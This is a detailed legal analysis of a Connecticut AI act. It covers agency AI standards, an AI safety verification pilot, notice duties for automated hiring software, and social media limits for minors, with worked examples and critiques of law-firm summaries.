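Since October 1, 2026, state agencies have had to follow standards set by the Office of Policy and Management and the Department of Administrative Services when they use AI to deliver public assistance, or in any other way that materially affects people's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare. Contractors acting for an agency must also comply. A separate rule covers agencies' purchases of AI for any purpose.

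Section 38 doesn't set a deadline for the two departments to publish their standards. Under an older law, the Office of Policy and Management already sets policies meant to keep agencies' AI from discriminating, so agencies had some rules to follow on October 1. On a strict reading, an agency can't go ahead with a use that no standard covers, because it has nothing to comply with.

The Connecticut General Assembly's definition of AI technology excludes cybersecurity tools, data analytics tools and systems in which AI is "incidental and not determinative". It isn't clear whether that condition applies to all three. If it applies only to systems, every data analytics tool is exempt, and an agency could argue that software for flagging suspected benefit fraud is a data analytics tool. The better reading is that data analytics tools are exempt only when their AI is incidental, because otherwise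 agencies could avoid the section by describing their software as analytics.

#### The 60-day posting rule

An agency that buys AI must also complete an impact assessment. It sends the assessment to the Commissioner of Administrative Services and posts it on its own website at least 60 days before deploying the system. It may remove information that identifies individuals.

Suppose an agency buys software to screen applications for food assistance. If it posts the assessment on October 1, 2026, it can deploy the software from November 30. To start on January 1, 2027, it must post the assessment by November 2, 2026.

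The 60 days give the public time to read the assessment, but section 38 doesn't create a right to comment, and the commissioner doesn't have to approve anything. The deadline depends on the date of deployment, not purchase, so an agency could sign a contract and post the assessment months later, when abandoning the system would be expensive.

The assessment rule covers AI that an agency procures, purchases or acquires. An agency whose own programmers built its software for screening applications would have to follow the standards on use but could argue that it didn't need an assessment. An agency could argue the same about software it bought before October 1. Section 38 itself contains no penalty and no remedy for someone whose application was rejected by an unassessed system.

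### The inventory and the academy

The Department of Administrative Services has until December 31, 2026 to complete an expanded inventory of the AI systems that agencies use, and must repeat it every year. The inventory already had to list each system's name, vendor and uses, whether it helped make decisions, and whether anyone had assessed its impact before the agency introduced it. The act adds three items:

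- the date of the last impact assessment;
- whether the system has access to personally identifiable information;
- its known risks to residents, communities and state employees.

The department must publish the results on the state's open data portal. The inventory covers every system that employs AI, including cybersecurity tools that are exempt from the limits on use, so it may be the easiest way to find systems that agencies bought before the posting rule began. But agencies must supply the details only "to the extent practicable based on available data", so some entries may be incomplete.

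The Board of Regents for Higher Education must establish the Connecticut AI Academy by the same day, on behalf of Charter Oak State College, a public online college. The academy must offer courses for people aged 13 to 20, small businesses, nonprofits, workers and schoolteachers, and award certificates or badges to those who complete them. The board must consult teachers' unions about the courses for schools.

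The board must establish the academy by the deadline, but the act doesn't specify how many courses must be ready. A website and a few courses would probably be enough.

### Outreach and reports in early 2027

From January 1, 2027, the Labor Department must tell everyone who claims unemployment benefits about the academy. The Secretary of the State must tell small businesses, the Department of Housing must work with housing authorities to reach residents, and programs that visit families at home must tell the parents of young children. From October 2026, the Treasurer has a similar duty to parents of children in the Connecticut Baby Bond Trust, a state investment program.

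The Treasurer, the Secretary of the State and the Department of Housing are required to tell people about the academy only "within available appropriations". The Labor Department's duty has no such limit, so people who have lost their jobs are the most likely to hear about the academy.

Two reports are due on January 1. The University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy must report on AI and the state's workforce, including effects on entry-level jobs, women and underrepresented groups. It must plan for several possible levels of AI adoption and recommend how the state should track layoffs associated with AI. Employers began answering the state's question about AI and layoffs only on October 1, so the institute will have at most three months of answers. Its advice on what to ask employers in the future may be more useful than any count of layoffs based on those answers.

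The other report comes from science advisers, but only if a legislative leader has asked the science academy to name an unpaid fellow. Four leaders can make this request, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research. The fellows and the working group have almost identically worded assignments to consider test facilities for AI safeguards, risk assessments and resources for state oversight. Their reports are due a month apart.

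### Training, the sandbox and state data

By July 1, 2027, a state advisory committee on technology talent must partner with colleges and other trainers to develop AI training programs, for example in writing prompts and in marketing for small businesses. The act sets no numerical target for this work, and it removed the committee's old goal of at least doubling the number of software developers and certain other technology workers in Connecticut by January 2026.

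State leaders already promote a similar program, the Tech Talent Accelerator, which helps colleges and businesses form partnerships (Lockhart, 2026, *CT leaders tout efforts to train workforce in AI*). It is unclear whether the committee intends to use the accelerator to meet the July deadline.

The state's next economic development plan, also due by July 1, 2027, must include a technology plan for the first time. The governor has 60 days to approve or reject the whole plan. If the governor does neither, it takes effect after the 60 days.

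On the same day, the economic development commissioner must start planning a regulatory sandbox, in which a company could test a new product for a limited time under looser rules, including those on licensing. For instance, a start-up might try an AI system for insurance claims on a few customers before meeting all the usual requirements. The commissioner must consult the officials responsible for banking, insurance, public health and administrative services, and ask states with sandboxes whether they would accept Connecticut's participants if it accepted theirs.

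No company can use the sandbox yet, because section 3 requires only a plan. The commissioner has until January 1, 2028 to recommend the necessary legislation to the governor and four committees. The legislature would then have to pass it, so the sandbox is unlikely to open before the middle of 2028.

The Chief Data Officer's review of state data is also due by January 1, 2028. Agencies already list their high-value data every year. Starting July 1, 2027, the officer must review those lists and publish data that businesses, nonprofits and others could use in AI systems. The officer and the agencies must decide what to remove to protect privacy, and write policies to keep the data from leading to unlawful discrimination. The work involves every executive branch agency and has to be done in six months, so the first release may consist mostly of data that are easy to clear.

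### How the verification pilot works

The pilot program on independent verification will test whether private organizations can check the safety of AI models. It now starts on October 1, 2027, under section 47 of Public Act 26-100. The details below come from section 33 of the act, which section 47 replaced, so applicants should use section 47.

An organization would first apply to the Department of Consumer Protection. For each risk it wanted to check, it would have to provide:

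1. a definition of the acceptable level of risk;
2. measures that can show whether keeping to that level leads to good outcomes;
3. a target for each measure, with the data behind it;
4. a method for testing whether models continue to meet the targets.

For example, to limit the risk that a chatbot encourages self-harm, an organization might accept no more than one harmful reply in 100,000 test conversations. It would also need a target for actual harm, such as a maximum number of serious incidents per million users. The organization could pass the conversation test and still fail if the incidents continued.

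The department could approve up to five organizations. Each would sign an agreement setting the scope of its work and minimum standards for its audits, and would report to the department every year. It would also need procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, such as new training data or a new use. The department could remove an organization if its checks were ineffective, or if a verified model caused the harm in question because of a serious flaw in those checks.

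The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research describes the pilot as a way to ensure compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy. Under section 33, the organizations would instead check models against best practices for preventing harm, so a model could pass and still break one of the act's other rules.

#### Verification as evidence

Companies would not have to take part. The main legal incentive is that a company could use its verification as evidence if a private party sued it over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model. The evidence would count only if the verification covered the harm at issue. For example, if a family sued over a teenager's self-harm, the company could show that an approved organization had verified its chatbot against that risk, but a verification against cyberattacks would not help.

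Even a relevant verification would not be a defense in itself. Under Section 33, a court or jury would decide how much weight to give it. The company could not use it against the Attorney General or a state agency, or in a suit over a privacy breach that caused no injury or property damage, although privacy is among the harms the pilot is meant to address. Developers that worry mostly about privacy claims or state enforcement would have little legal reason to join.

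A company would lose the benefit if it had acted recklessly or worse, misled the organization, or failed to make a correction the organization required. This exception is awkwardly drafted because it removes the whole rule on evidence, including the part that keeps verifications out of the state's own cases. Under a literal reading, a reckless company might be able to offer its verification against the Attorney General when a careful one could not. A court would probably avoid that result, since the exception is plainly meant as a penalty.

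Section 33 has no rule on who pays for the checks. If developers pay, as companies pay their financial auditors, an organization could attract customers by being lenient. Applicants would have to show how they avoid conflicts of interest, and the department could remove an organization that wasn't independent. But the department would have to supervise all this within its available budget.

Section 33 required the department to evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, using criteria written by the university institute. The institute would report to the legislature by January 31, 2029. A start in October 2027 leaves fifteen months to approve organizations, verify models and measure the results, so the evaluation may have little evidence about whether verified models cause less harm. The legislature would still have its 2029 and 2030 sessions to extend or change the pilot before it ended on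 June 30, 2030.

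## Automated employment technology: in law since October 2026, binding from October 2027

Sections 7 to 12 of the act have been law since October 1, 2026, but employers don't have to tell anyone about their hiring software until October 1, 2027. The three sections that create the duties each include the later date. Section 8 covers developers of technology "deployed in the state on or after October 1, 2027", and sections 9 and 10 cover employers that deploy it on or after that date.

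The earlier date has one clear use. Section 13, on discrimination complaints, started on the same day and uses section 7's definition of the software. If section 7 had started a year later, courts would have had to apply a term whose definition wasn't yet law.

There is less reason for the other five sections to start early. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, lists the enforcement structure and the limits on disclosing trade secrets among the provisions that began in October 2026. But the Attorney General has no violations to enforce against yet, and the trade secret limits have no effect until someone has to disclose information. Section 8 also lets a developer take over an employer's duties by contract, so the two can agree on this before the duties begin, though they could probably have signed such a contract anyway. The legislature could have started sections 8 to 12 in October 2027 with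 almost the same result. The drafters probably gave all six sections the same date because they belong together.

### Summaries with the wrong year

*Nearly 100 Connecticut Laws Take Effect October 1*, from the Danbury radio station WLAD, includes disclosure rules for employers that screen applicants with AI. Those rules don't bind employers until October 2027. The Attorney General's September release and the Newsweek article on layoffs also give a date a year too early. An employer that used a chatbot to screen an applicant in November 2026 without telling her it was a machine didn't violate section 9.

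Law firms and consultants more often misdate the developer's duty. ArentFox Schiff's *Connecticut Takes Aim at AI in Employment Decisions With SB 5* says developers must supply information to employers from October 1, 2026. King and Ray (2026), in *Connecticut Passes Law Significantly Regulating Use of AI in Employment*, and Boudjalis (2026), in *Connecticut's New AI Law*, give the same date. Section 8 limits the duty to technology deployed from October 2027, a date that LexBlog gives correctly. The earlier date also wouldn't make sense, because developers have to supply only what employers need for their notices, which aren't due until October 2027. King and Ray give no start date for the notice of interaction, so a reader could easily assume that it began in October 2026 too.

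Schwartz correctly states in *AI Bill Passes General Assembly; Broad Workforce Bill Follows* (2026) that the framework starts in 2026 but the notices apply to deployments from October 2027. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* (2026) also gives October 1, 2027 for the notices.

Two summaries describe the committee version instead of the act. K&L Gates' *Connecticut Passes Legislation Regulating the Use of AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) and Holland & Knight both say that employers must explain adverse decisions, a duty the Senate removed. The phrase "automated employment-related decision process" is an easy sign of this mistake, because the act uses "technology" instead of "process".

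The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026) follows the amended bill but makes a smaller mistake by listing the contents of the written notice under the condition "if the decision is not adverse". The act has no such condition, and one would be unworkable because the employer has to send the notice before making the decision.

### What counts as automated employment technology

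Under section 7 of the Connecticut General Assembly's text, software is automated employment technology if it meets three conditions:

- It processes personal data.
- It uses computation to generate an output, such as a prediction, ranking, score or recommendation.
- The output is a substantial factor used to make or materially influence an employment-related decision.

The definition doesn't mention AI. A spreadsheet could qualify if an employer uses it to add up points for experience and test results, then interviews the top scorers. ArentFox Schiff and King and Ray both describe spreadsheets as exempt, but section 7 exempts ordinary software only "insofar as" it does not make or materially influence a decision. The definition also excludes systems whose use is incidental to the decision, and purely descriptive, diagnostic or statistical information that the employer doesn't rely on.

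A "substantial factor" is one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision about an individual in Connecticut. This is awkward to apply because the employer must send the notice before the decision but can't know until afterward whether the software altered the outcome. A score may not change the outcome if a recruiter reads every application first and then sees a score that matches her judgment, but if she opens only the ten applications with the highest scores, it changes the outcome for some of the applicants she skips. The practical test is whether the employer plans to use the output in a way that could change who gets the job. Holland & Knight's definition, which includes any factor "capable of altering" the outcome, would be easier to apply, but it comes from the committee version of the bill.

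#### Covered and excluded decisions

The rules cover decisions to hire, promote, discipline or dismiss someone, to renew their employment, or to select them for training or an apprenticeship. They also cover decisions about tenure and the terms, privileges or conditions of employment. All these decisions are covered only if they are based on the individual's personal data. Rejecting an application before the interview should count as a hiring decision, because it ends the person's chance of getting the job. Software that chooses who sees a job advertisement is probably outside the rules. Holland & Knight includes decisions to recruit, but that word isn't in the act's list.

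Section 7 excludes decisions that make only a nonmaterial change to someone's tasks, responsibilities, hours or assignments. It also excludes decisions about workplace health and safety, scheduling and planning, and productivity monitoring. Ropes & Gray point out that data from exempt monitoring can still be used in a decision that the rules cover, such as whom to dismiss.

| What the software does | Do the rules cover it? |
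|---|---|
| Ranks applicants so that a recruiter can interview those at the top | Yes |
| Finds a time for each interview | Probably not, because it doesn't affect who gets the job |
| Counts the orders each warehouse worker packs | No, if the employer uses the counts only to monitor productivity |
| Uses those counts to recommend whom to dismiss | Yes, if the recommendation is a substantial factor |
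| Assigns next week's shifts | No, this is scheduling |
| Cuts one worker from 40 hours a week to 15 | Unclear |

The last example is unclear because two exclusions lead to different results. A cut of this size is a material change in hours, so the first exclusion doesn't apply. But the scheduling exclusion has no limit on the size of the change. ArentFox Schiff lists workforce scheduling systems among the technology the act covers, which is too broad because it includes software that only assigns shifts.

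The act's geographical reach is also open to argument. Proskauer read it as covering employers that do business in Connecticut or accept job applications from its residents. But Section 7 defines a deployer as someone who does business in Connecticut and deploys the technology there. An Ohio company whose only link with the state is one applicant from New Haven could argue that it isn't a deployer.

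### One hiring decision, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer in Waterbury needs a payroll clerk, and 180 people apply. On October 18, 2027, the company starts using screening software it bought from a developer. A chatbot asks each applicant about their experience, and the software scores the answers together with the applicant's résumé. The human resources manager then interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants.

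#### What the developer supplies

The developer must give the manufacturer all the information it needs for its notices. ArentFox Schiff and King and Ray object that the act doesn't list this information, so it may not exist when an employer asks for it. But much of it can be inferred from what the written notice must contain. The manufacturer needs to know what personal data the software uses, where the data come from and how the software assesses them. The developer may struggle to explain the assessment if the score comes from a machine-learning model, because it may not know exactly why the model ranks one applicant above another. King and Ray leave open whether a developer would have to create information it doesn't already have.

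A developer has duties only if the technology was advertised, marketed, configured, contracted for, sold or licensed for use in materially influencing employment decisions. If the manager had instead pasted the résumés into a general-purpose chatbot and asked for the ten best candidates, the chatbot's developer would probably have no duty to help. The manufacturer would still have to notify the applicants and work out for itself how to describe the assessment. But section 8 doesn't specify who must do the configuring, so an employer that set up the chatbot for hiring might argue that its own configuration gave the developer a duty.

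A company that builds its own screening software is both developer and deployer, so it has to produce the information itself.

#### The notice of interaction

The screening chatbot interacts with applicants, so the manufacturer must ensure each applicant who uses it learns, in plain language, that they are interacting with automated employment technology. Section 9 sets no time for this notice and doesn't require it to be in writing, but a message at the start of the chat would be the obvious choice.

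No notice is necessary if it would be obvious to a reasonable person that they are interacting with such technology. This exception may be narrower than it looks. Most applicants would recognize a chat window labeled "virtual assistant" as software, but they might think it was only collecting their details when it was scoring their answers. Schwartz also mentions video interviews in which software analyzes the applicant's voice or facial expressions. An applicant can see that she is talking to a camera but not that software is assessing her tone. An employer would take a risk by relying on the exception in either case.

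#### The written notice before the decision

Section 10 requires a separate written notice to each applicant with six items.

| Required item | What the manufacturer might write |
|---|---|
| That it has deployed automated employment technology | We use software to help decide whom to interview |
| The technology's purpose and the nature of the decision | It scores applicants for the payroll clerk job, and we interview the ten with the highest scores |
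| The technology's trade name | The name under which the developer sells it |
| The categories of personal data and how the software will assess them | It compares your work history, qualifications and chat answers with the requirements of the job |
| The sources of the data | Your résumé, your application form and the chat |
| Contact information for the deployer | The human resources office's email address and telephone number |

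The sources may be the most useful item for applicants. If the software also collected information from social media profiles, which applicants might not otherwise suspect, the manufacturer would have to disclose it.

The notice must arrive before the decision, but the law sets no minimum interval between them. If the software rejects people as soon as they finish the chat, a notice sent the next day is too late. The safest place for the notice is on the application form, before the chat begins. The manufacturer could combine it with the notice of interaction, as long as the text is in plain language and each applicant receives it.

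The act gives applicants no right to refuse the software, ask for a human decision or receive an explanation after a rejection. In Waterbury, the 170 applicants who don't get an interview may never learn their scores. According to Holland & Knight, Colorado's law will take effect on January 1, 2027 and, unlike Connecticut's, will let people ask for human review of an adverse decision. ArentFox Schiff adds that Colorado's law requires a detailed notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome.

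#### Withholding trade secrets

The developer might refuse to reveal how much weight its software gives to each part of a résumé, claiming that this is a trade secret. Section 11 allows that, but the developer must tell the manufacturer that it is withholding information and on what basis. The manufacturer must do the same if it withholds protected information from applicants. Section 11 requires notice to whoever would otherwise have received the information, including employers, although the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research mentions only notices to employees and applicants.

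These two steps leave a gap if the developer never tells the manufacturer about the weights. The manufacturer can then argue that it isn't withholding them from applicants, because it doesn't know them, and applicants might receive a vague description without learning that anything was missing. A careful employer would pass on the developer's notice. The exception doesn't excuse an employer from the rest of the notice to applicants. A product's trade name, for example, can hardly be a secret if the developer advertises it.

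#### Moving the duties to the developer

The manufacturer can avoid much of this work if the developer agrees to take over its duties. The contract must be binding and clearly state which duties the developer assumes. This arrangement makes most sense when the developer runs the application website and already communicates with applicants. A general promise to comply with all applicable laws is probably not clear enough.

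Sections 9 and 10 both make an exception for these contracts. On the natural reading, if the developer agrees to send a notice and doesn't, the developer, not the manufacturer, violates the act. The manufacturer remains responsible for any duty the contract leaves out. For example, if the developer agrees only to display the message at the start of the chat, the manufacturer must still send the written notice.

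### Software first used in March 2027

How the rules apply is less clear if the manufacturer first used the same software in March 2027 and is still using it to fill jobs in November. Section 7 defines "deploy" as "to put an automated employment-related decision technology into use". That could mean the company deploys the software once, in March, or again each time it fills a job.

On the narrow reading, the manufacturer deployed the software in March, before the duties began, and never has to give notices about it. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of putting something into use, which is to start using it. The legislature could have written "uses" in sections 9 and 10, as it wrote "the use of" such technology in section 13. Boudjalis adopts the narrow reading and applies the notices to "newly deployed" tools.

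On the broad reading, the manufacturer must give notices for its November decisions. Section 10 supports this reading by tying deployment to a particular decision. It covers an employer that deploys the technology "to generate any output" for a decision about an employee or applicant, and it requires the notice before "such" decision. The manufacturer arguably puts its software into use again each time it runs it on a new group of applicants. Section 8 adds slight support, because technology that "is deployed" after a certain date could include technology already in service.

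The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research paraphrases "deploys" as "uses" when it describes the duties, which supports the broad reading. ArentFox Schiff and *Connecticut*, a short DLA Piper summary (Djuric, 2026), also refer to any employer that "uses" a covered system from October 2027. None of the three explains the choice of word, so "uses" may simply be plainer English. The research office's analysis deserves more weight than the others because it is dated April 22, 2026, nine days before the House voted, so members could have relied on it. But under section 1-2z of the General Statutes, a Connecticut court would consider it only if the act's text was ambiguous or led to absurd or unworkable results.

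Most other firms use the act's verb without discussing the problem. For example, Fisher Phillips' *Connecticut Employers Need to Prepare for New Workplace AI Law* describes the duties of employers that "deploy" a tool. Ogletree Deakins explains the verb as "puts into use", which repeats the definition.

The narrow reading would have odd results. Two people could apply for similar jobs on the same day in 2029, and only one would receive a notice, because the other employer had bought its software earlier. Employers would also have a reason to adopt new software before October 2027. A legislature that wanted to exempt older systems permanently would normally say so. An employer could answer that new rules often exempt existing systems, and that a company shouldn't have to reconstruct how an old product works.

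Updates make the narrow reading hard to apply as well. If the developer replaces the model behind the scores in December 2027, it isn't clear whether the manufacturer is still using the technology it deployed in March. Many developers update their products often, so an exemption for older software might not last long.

The broad reading seems somewhat better, mainly because section 10 links deployment to decisions. The case is weaker for the notice of interaction, since section 9 has no such link, but a court would probably want the same verb to have the same meaning in both sections. Employers also have a practical reason to follow the broad reading, because only the Connecticut Attorney General can enforce these sections, and the office's release describes the written notice as necessary "when using AI" to make a decision. The release is a short public summary, not a legal opinion, but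 it suggests that the office would not readily accept the narrow reading.

An employer that decides to give notices for older software may have trouble getting the information it needs from the developer. Section 8 has the same ambiguity, so the developer could argue that it owes nothing for a product deployed in March. The manufacturer would be wise to have its contract require the developer to supply the information.

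### The 60-day cure period

Under section 12, the Attorney General "may" offer 60 days to cure before suing over violations from October 1, 2027, when the duties begin, to December 31, 2027. The offer is therefore discretionary, as both Ropes & Gray and King and Ray write. Boudjalis incorrectly describes it as mandatory.

Suppose the manufacturer leaves the written notice out of two application forms. The software rejects one applicant on December 30, 2027 and another on January 2, 2028.

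| | December 30, 2027 | January 2, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Can the Attorney General sue without first offering time to cure? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the office offer 60 days under section 12? | Yes, if it decides that a cure is possible | No |
| Deadline if the company receives the offer on January 20, 2028 | March 20, 2028 | None |
| Effect of curing the violation in time | Apparently prevents a suit over it | No guaranteed protection |

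The difference is smaller than it first appears, because the Attorney General could respond to the January violation with an informal warning and decide not to sue if the company fixed the problem. But section 12 would not guarantee this. For the December violation, an offer under section 12 gives the company a fixed period to cure the violation, and the Attorney General may sue only if it fails to do so.

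A missing written notice may be impossible to cure, because the manufacturer had to provide it before rejecting the applicant. If the job is still open, the manufacturer could send the notice and reconsider the application. If someone else has started work, the most it can do is apologize and correct the form for future applicants, and the Attorney General might not accept that as a cure. Other violations are easier to fix. A developer can hand over missing information, and an employer that withheld a trade secret can send the explanation it left out.

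An employer that repeats a mistake into the new year can't rely on being offered time to cure every violation. Suppose the manufacturer rejects 40 applicants without notice in December and ten more in January. If each missing notice is a separate violation, the Attorney General could offer time to cure the first 40 and sue immediately over the other ten. Even a company that expects an offer needs to correct its forms by December 31.

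The same date matters to an employer that relies on the narrow reading of "deploy". If the Attorney General disagrees with that reading in November 2027, the office can offer the employer 60 days to start giving notices. From January 2028, the employer could first learn of the disagreement from a lawsuit.

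## Social media and minors: rules from January 1, 2028

Section 39, the last section of the act to take effect, begins on January 1, 2028, the day after the cure period for employment software ends. It restricts how social media platforms choose what to show minors, when they may send minors certain notifications, and who may contact them. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Promoting the Safety of Minors on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a separate bill that reached the House in March, already contained the same rules and start date.

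Minors in Connecticut have some protection before the 2028 rules begin. Since July 1, 2026, the state's data privacy law has banned design features meant to keep minors online longer, according to CT by the Numbers' *Attorney General Tong Warns Big Tech*. Messaging apps must also by default block unsolicited messages from adults to minors.

### Which platforms and feeds

Section 39 of SB 5 defines a covered platform as any website, app or online service that recommends, selects or prioritizes text, images or video that its users post or share, and does so as a significant part of its service. It exempts government services, platforms that mainly help people sell goods, and platforms that schools use solely for education under a student-data contract.

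Connecticut's law has no minimum size for covered platforms, so a hobby forum with 500 members could be covered. The regulations under New York's similar law exempt platforms with fewer than 5 million monthly users, and those with fewer than 20,000 monthly users who are minors, unless minors are the main audience, according to Davis Polk's *Connecticut’s AI legislation*.

Section 39 can cover a platform even if its feed isn't personalized. A forum that shows everyone the same list of popular posts "prioritizes" them, so it would have to display the health warning described below. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research includes personalization in its definition of a covered platform and leaves news, sports and video game services out of its definition of a social media platform, but section 39 contains neither limit.

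The strictest rules apply to personalized recommendations. A recommendation is personalized if the platform bases it, even partly, on any information associated with the user or the user's device. A typical example is a feed that shows more cooking videos to someone who watched two of them to the end.

### The age check

A platform may show a personalized feed to someone in Connecticut if it has used "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to determine that the person is an adult. If the person is a minor, the platform needs verifiable consent from a parent or guardian. Platforms must therefore check adults' ages before showing them a personalized feed.

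The act doesn't name any methods for determining a user's age. A platform might ask for an identity document, estimate age from a photograph or infer it from how someone uses the account. A birth date typed in at sign-up is probably too weak on its own. Connecticut, unlike California and New York, doesn't authorize an agency to issue rules on acceptable methods, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

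If a reasonable check leaves a user's age unclear, the platform must presume that the user is an adult. Once it actually knows that the user is a minor, for example because she tells customer support that she is 15, it must treat her as one. Presuming adulthood gives platforms a reason to choose methods that leave many ages unclear. The main safeguard is the requirement that the method be commercially reasonable.

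The presumption applies only to the rules on feeds. A platform may omit the warning only for users it has "reasonably determined" to be adults.

| What the platform has found | Personalized feed | Health warning | Default settings for minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is an adult | Allowed | Not necessary | Do not apply |
| The user is a minor, and a parent consents | Allowed, one hour a day by default | Necessary | Apply |
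| The user is a minor, and no parent consents | Not allowed | Necessary | Apply |
| A reasonable check left the age unclear | Allowed | Necessary | Apply if the user is in fact a minor |

The last row could cause trouble for platforms because the default settings protect anyone under 18, and section 39 has no exception for a platform that couldn't tell a user was a minor. The text doesn't rule out penalizing a platform for failing to protect a minor whom the same section required it to presume was an adult, though a court might hesitate to do so.

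#### Deleting the data

A platform must delete the information it collects for an age check immediately after attempting the check, whether or not it succeeds, and may not use the information for anything else. The same rule covers information it collects to obtain a parent's consent. The only exception is information the platform needs to keep or use to comply with federal law or another state law.

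A platform that deletes a scanned driver's license can presumably still record the result of the check, since it would otherwise have to repeat the check at every visit. But it would have little evidence if the Attorney General later asked how it had reached that result. The deletion rule covers only information the platform collects for the check, so a platform that estimates ages from viewing records it already keeps for other reasons probably doesn't have to delete those records.

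#### A parent's consent

The act doesn't define "verifiable" consent. Ticking a box marked "I am the parent" is very unlikely to be enough, because a teenager could do it. A platform also can't pressure families that refuse consent. It may not withhold a feature, make the service worse or raise the price because of the ban on personalized recommendations, unless it has to do so to comply.

### Recommendations that remain allowed

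A platform needs neither an age check nor a parent's consent to recommend posts in any of these ways:

- using information that it doesn't persistently associate with the user or device and that doesn't concern the user's earlier interactions with other people's posts;
- using the user's privacy or accessibility settings, or technical information about the device;
- following the user's express request to see, block or reorder particular posts, or posts from accounts and groups to which the user subscribes;
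- delivering direct, private messages;
- answering a specific search;
- showing the next item in an existing series from the same source;
- doing what another part of section 39 requires, such as blocking certain content.

A 15-year-old without a parent's consent can therefore still follow her friends, search for guitar lessons and watch the second part of a video after the first. A platform can also show everyone the same popular posts, because that doesn't involve information about the user. California's law has a similar list but, unlike Connecticut's, allows the next item in a series only if it doesn't play automatically.

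### Default settings and the health warning

By default, an account belonging to a minor must have four restrictions:

- The minor can use personalized feeds for at most one hour a day.
- Notifications about personalized recommendations can arrive only between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. Eastern time.
- Only users connected to the minor can see or respond to the minor's posts or exchange messages with the minor.
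- The minor cannot see "sensitive content".

The one-hour limit matters only after a parent has consented, because a known minor without that consent gets no personalized feed. A parent can change the daily limit and the notification hours.

It is less clear who can change the contact setting. Platforms must give parents a tool that restricts an account to connected users, but that restriction is already the default. The Future of Privacy Forum finds it unclear how the two fit together. One possible explanation is that teenagers can turn the setting off and parents can use the tool to turn it back on. But CT by the Numbers reports that, according to the Attorney General's office, only a parent can change any of the default settings.

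The definition of sensitive content may be narrow in practice, although Sidley and the Future of Privacy Forum both call it broad. It covers only what the platform itself deems a violation of its community standards, so a platform with permissive standards would have little to block. Many platforms already remove posts that violate their standards for everyone, so the setting would matter most for posts that a platform labels or demotes but doesn't remove.

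The health warning doesn't depend on the type of feed, and section 39 doesn't let a parent turn it off. In its prescribed wording, the Surgeon General has warned that social media may benefit some young users but "is associated with significant mental health harms" and hasn't been proven safe for them. It must appear in black letters on a white background with a black border, at these times:

- When the user first opens the platform each day, it must fill at least 75 percent of the screen for at least 30 seconds, and the user can't dismiss it.
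- After three hours of use that day, and after each further hour, it must fill at least 25 percent of the screen for at least 10 seconds, unless the user closes it.

### One day's use by a 15-year-old

Suppose a 15-year-old in Bridgeport uses a video platform on Saturday, January 8, 2028. The platform knows her age. Her mother has consented to personalized recommendations and has not changed the default settings. The times below don't include the seconds she spends looking at warnings.

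| Time | What happens | Personalized feed so far | Total use so far | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:30 a.m. | The platform has a video to suggest | None | None | Wait until 8:00 to notify her |
| 9:00 a.m. | She opens the app | None | None | Show the large warning for 30 seconds |
| 9:00–9:40 a.m. | She watches her personalized feed | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | Nothing more |
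| 1:00–2:20 p.m. | She messages friends, and a stranger tries to write to her | 40 minutes | 2 hours | Block the stranger's message |
| 4:00–4:20 p.m. | She returns to her personalized feed | 1 hour | 2 hours 20 minutes | Close the feed for the day |
| 4:20–5:00 p.m. | She watches accounts she follows | 1 hour | 3 hours | Show the small warning at 5:00 |
| 7:00–8:00 p.m. | She searches for videos and messages friends | 1 hour | 4 hours | Show the small warning at 8:00 |
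| 9:00 p.m. | She puts her phone away | 1 hour | 4 hours | Send no more recommendation notifications until 8:00 a.m. |

She could have stayed on the app until midnight, because the default settings don't close the platform at night. A friend's message could have set off a notification at 11 p.m., since the limit on notification hours covers only those about personalized recommendations. WilmerHale's summary leaves out this condition and describes a curfew on notifications in general. The limits also apply to each platform separately, so with her mother's consent she could spend an hour on the personalized feed of a second app.

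The table assumes that the 40 minutes she spends watching accounts she follows don't count toward the hour. The limit covers recommendations made "in the manner set forth" in the rule on personalized feeds. The act uses the same phrase for the recommendations it prohibits, which suggests that the phrase doesn't include the kinds the act allows. On a strict reading, though, the 40 minutes would count, because a platform uses information about her when it shows accounts she has chosen.

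### The yearly figures

By March 1 each year, starting in 2028, a platform must publish four sets of figures about its Connecticut users for the previous calendar year, in a form that the Attorney General prescribes:

1. the total number of users;
2. the share of users for whom it obtained a parent's consent to personalized recommendations;
3. the shares of users with and without the default settings for minors;
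4. the average time users spent on the platform per day, by age and hour of day.

The Attorney General's office has described these figures as including the number of minors on each platform, but the act doesn't require that number, and the shares are percentages of users of all ages. If a platform has a million users in Connecticut, including 100,000 minors, and has a parent's consent for 30,000 of those minors, it would publish a share of 3 percent. Readers couldn't tell that parents had consented for 30 percent of the minors. The Attorney General might be able to fix this through the form, though a platform could object to publishing more than the act lists.

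The first disclosure covers 2027, before any of the duties begin. Platforms that kept the records will still be able to report the total number of users and the average time they spent. The accuracy of figures by age will depend on the age information platforms had in 2027, which for many users may be an invented birth date.

The other two items will contain little data. No platform will have needed a parent's consent under section 39 in 2027, so the natural answer for that item is zero. A company that starts collecting consents early might still want to count them. Some platforms already make teenagers' accounts private, but few are likely to have had all four default settings, and the act doesn't specify how to count an account with only some of them.

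The first disclosure could still be useful as a baseline. When platforms publish their 2028 figures in March 2029, readers will be able to see whether teenagers spent less time online after the rules began and whether late-night use fell. A change wouldn't prove that the rules caused it, especially if better age checks had moved many users from one age group to another.

### Whether families can sue

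Section 39 doesn't reserve enforcement to the Attorney General. Davis Polk concludes that all CUTPA remedies are available, including private suits, in which a court may award lawyers' fees. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds a private right of action. Wiggin and Dana's table of the year's new CUTPA violations lists section 39 as the only one in the act that the Attorney General doesn't have exclusive power to enforce.

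WilmerHale writes that only the Attorney General can enforce section 39, and Sidley writes that the whole act has no private right of action. Neither firm cites any words in section 39 that would have this effect. Several other sections of the act include the phrase "solely by the Attorney General", so a court would probably treat its absence from section 39 as deliberate.

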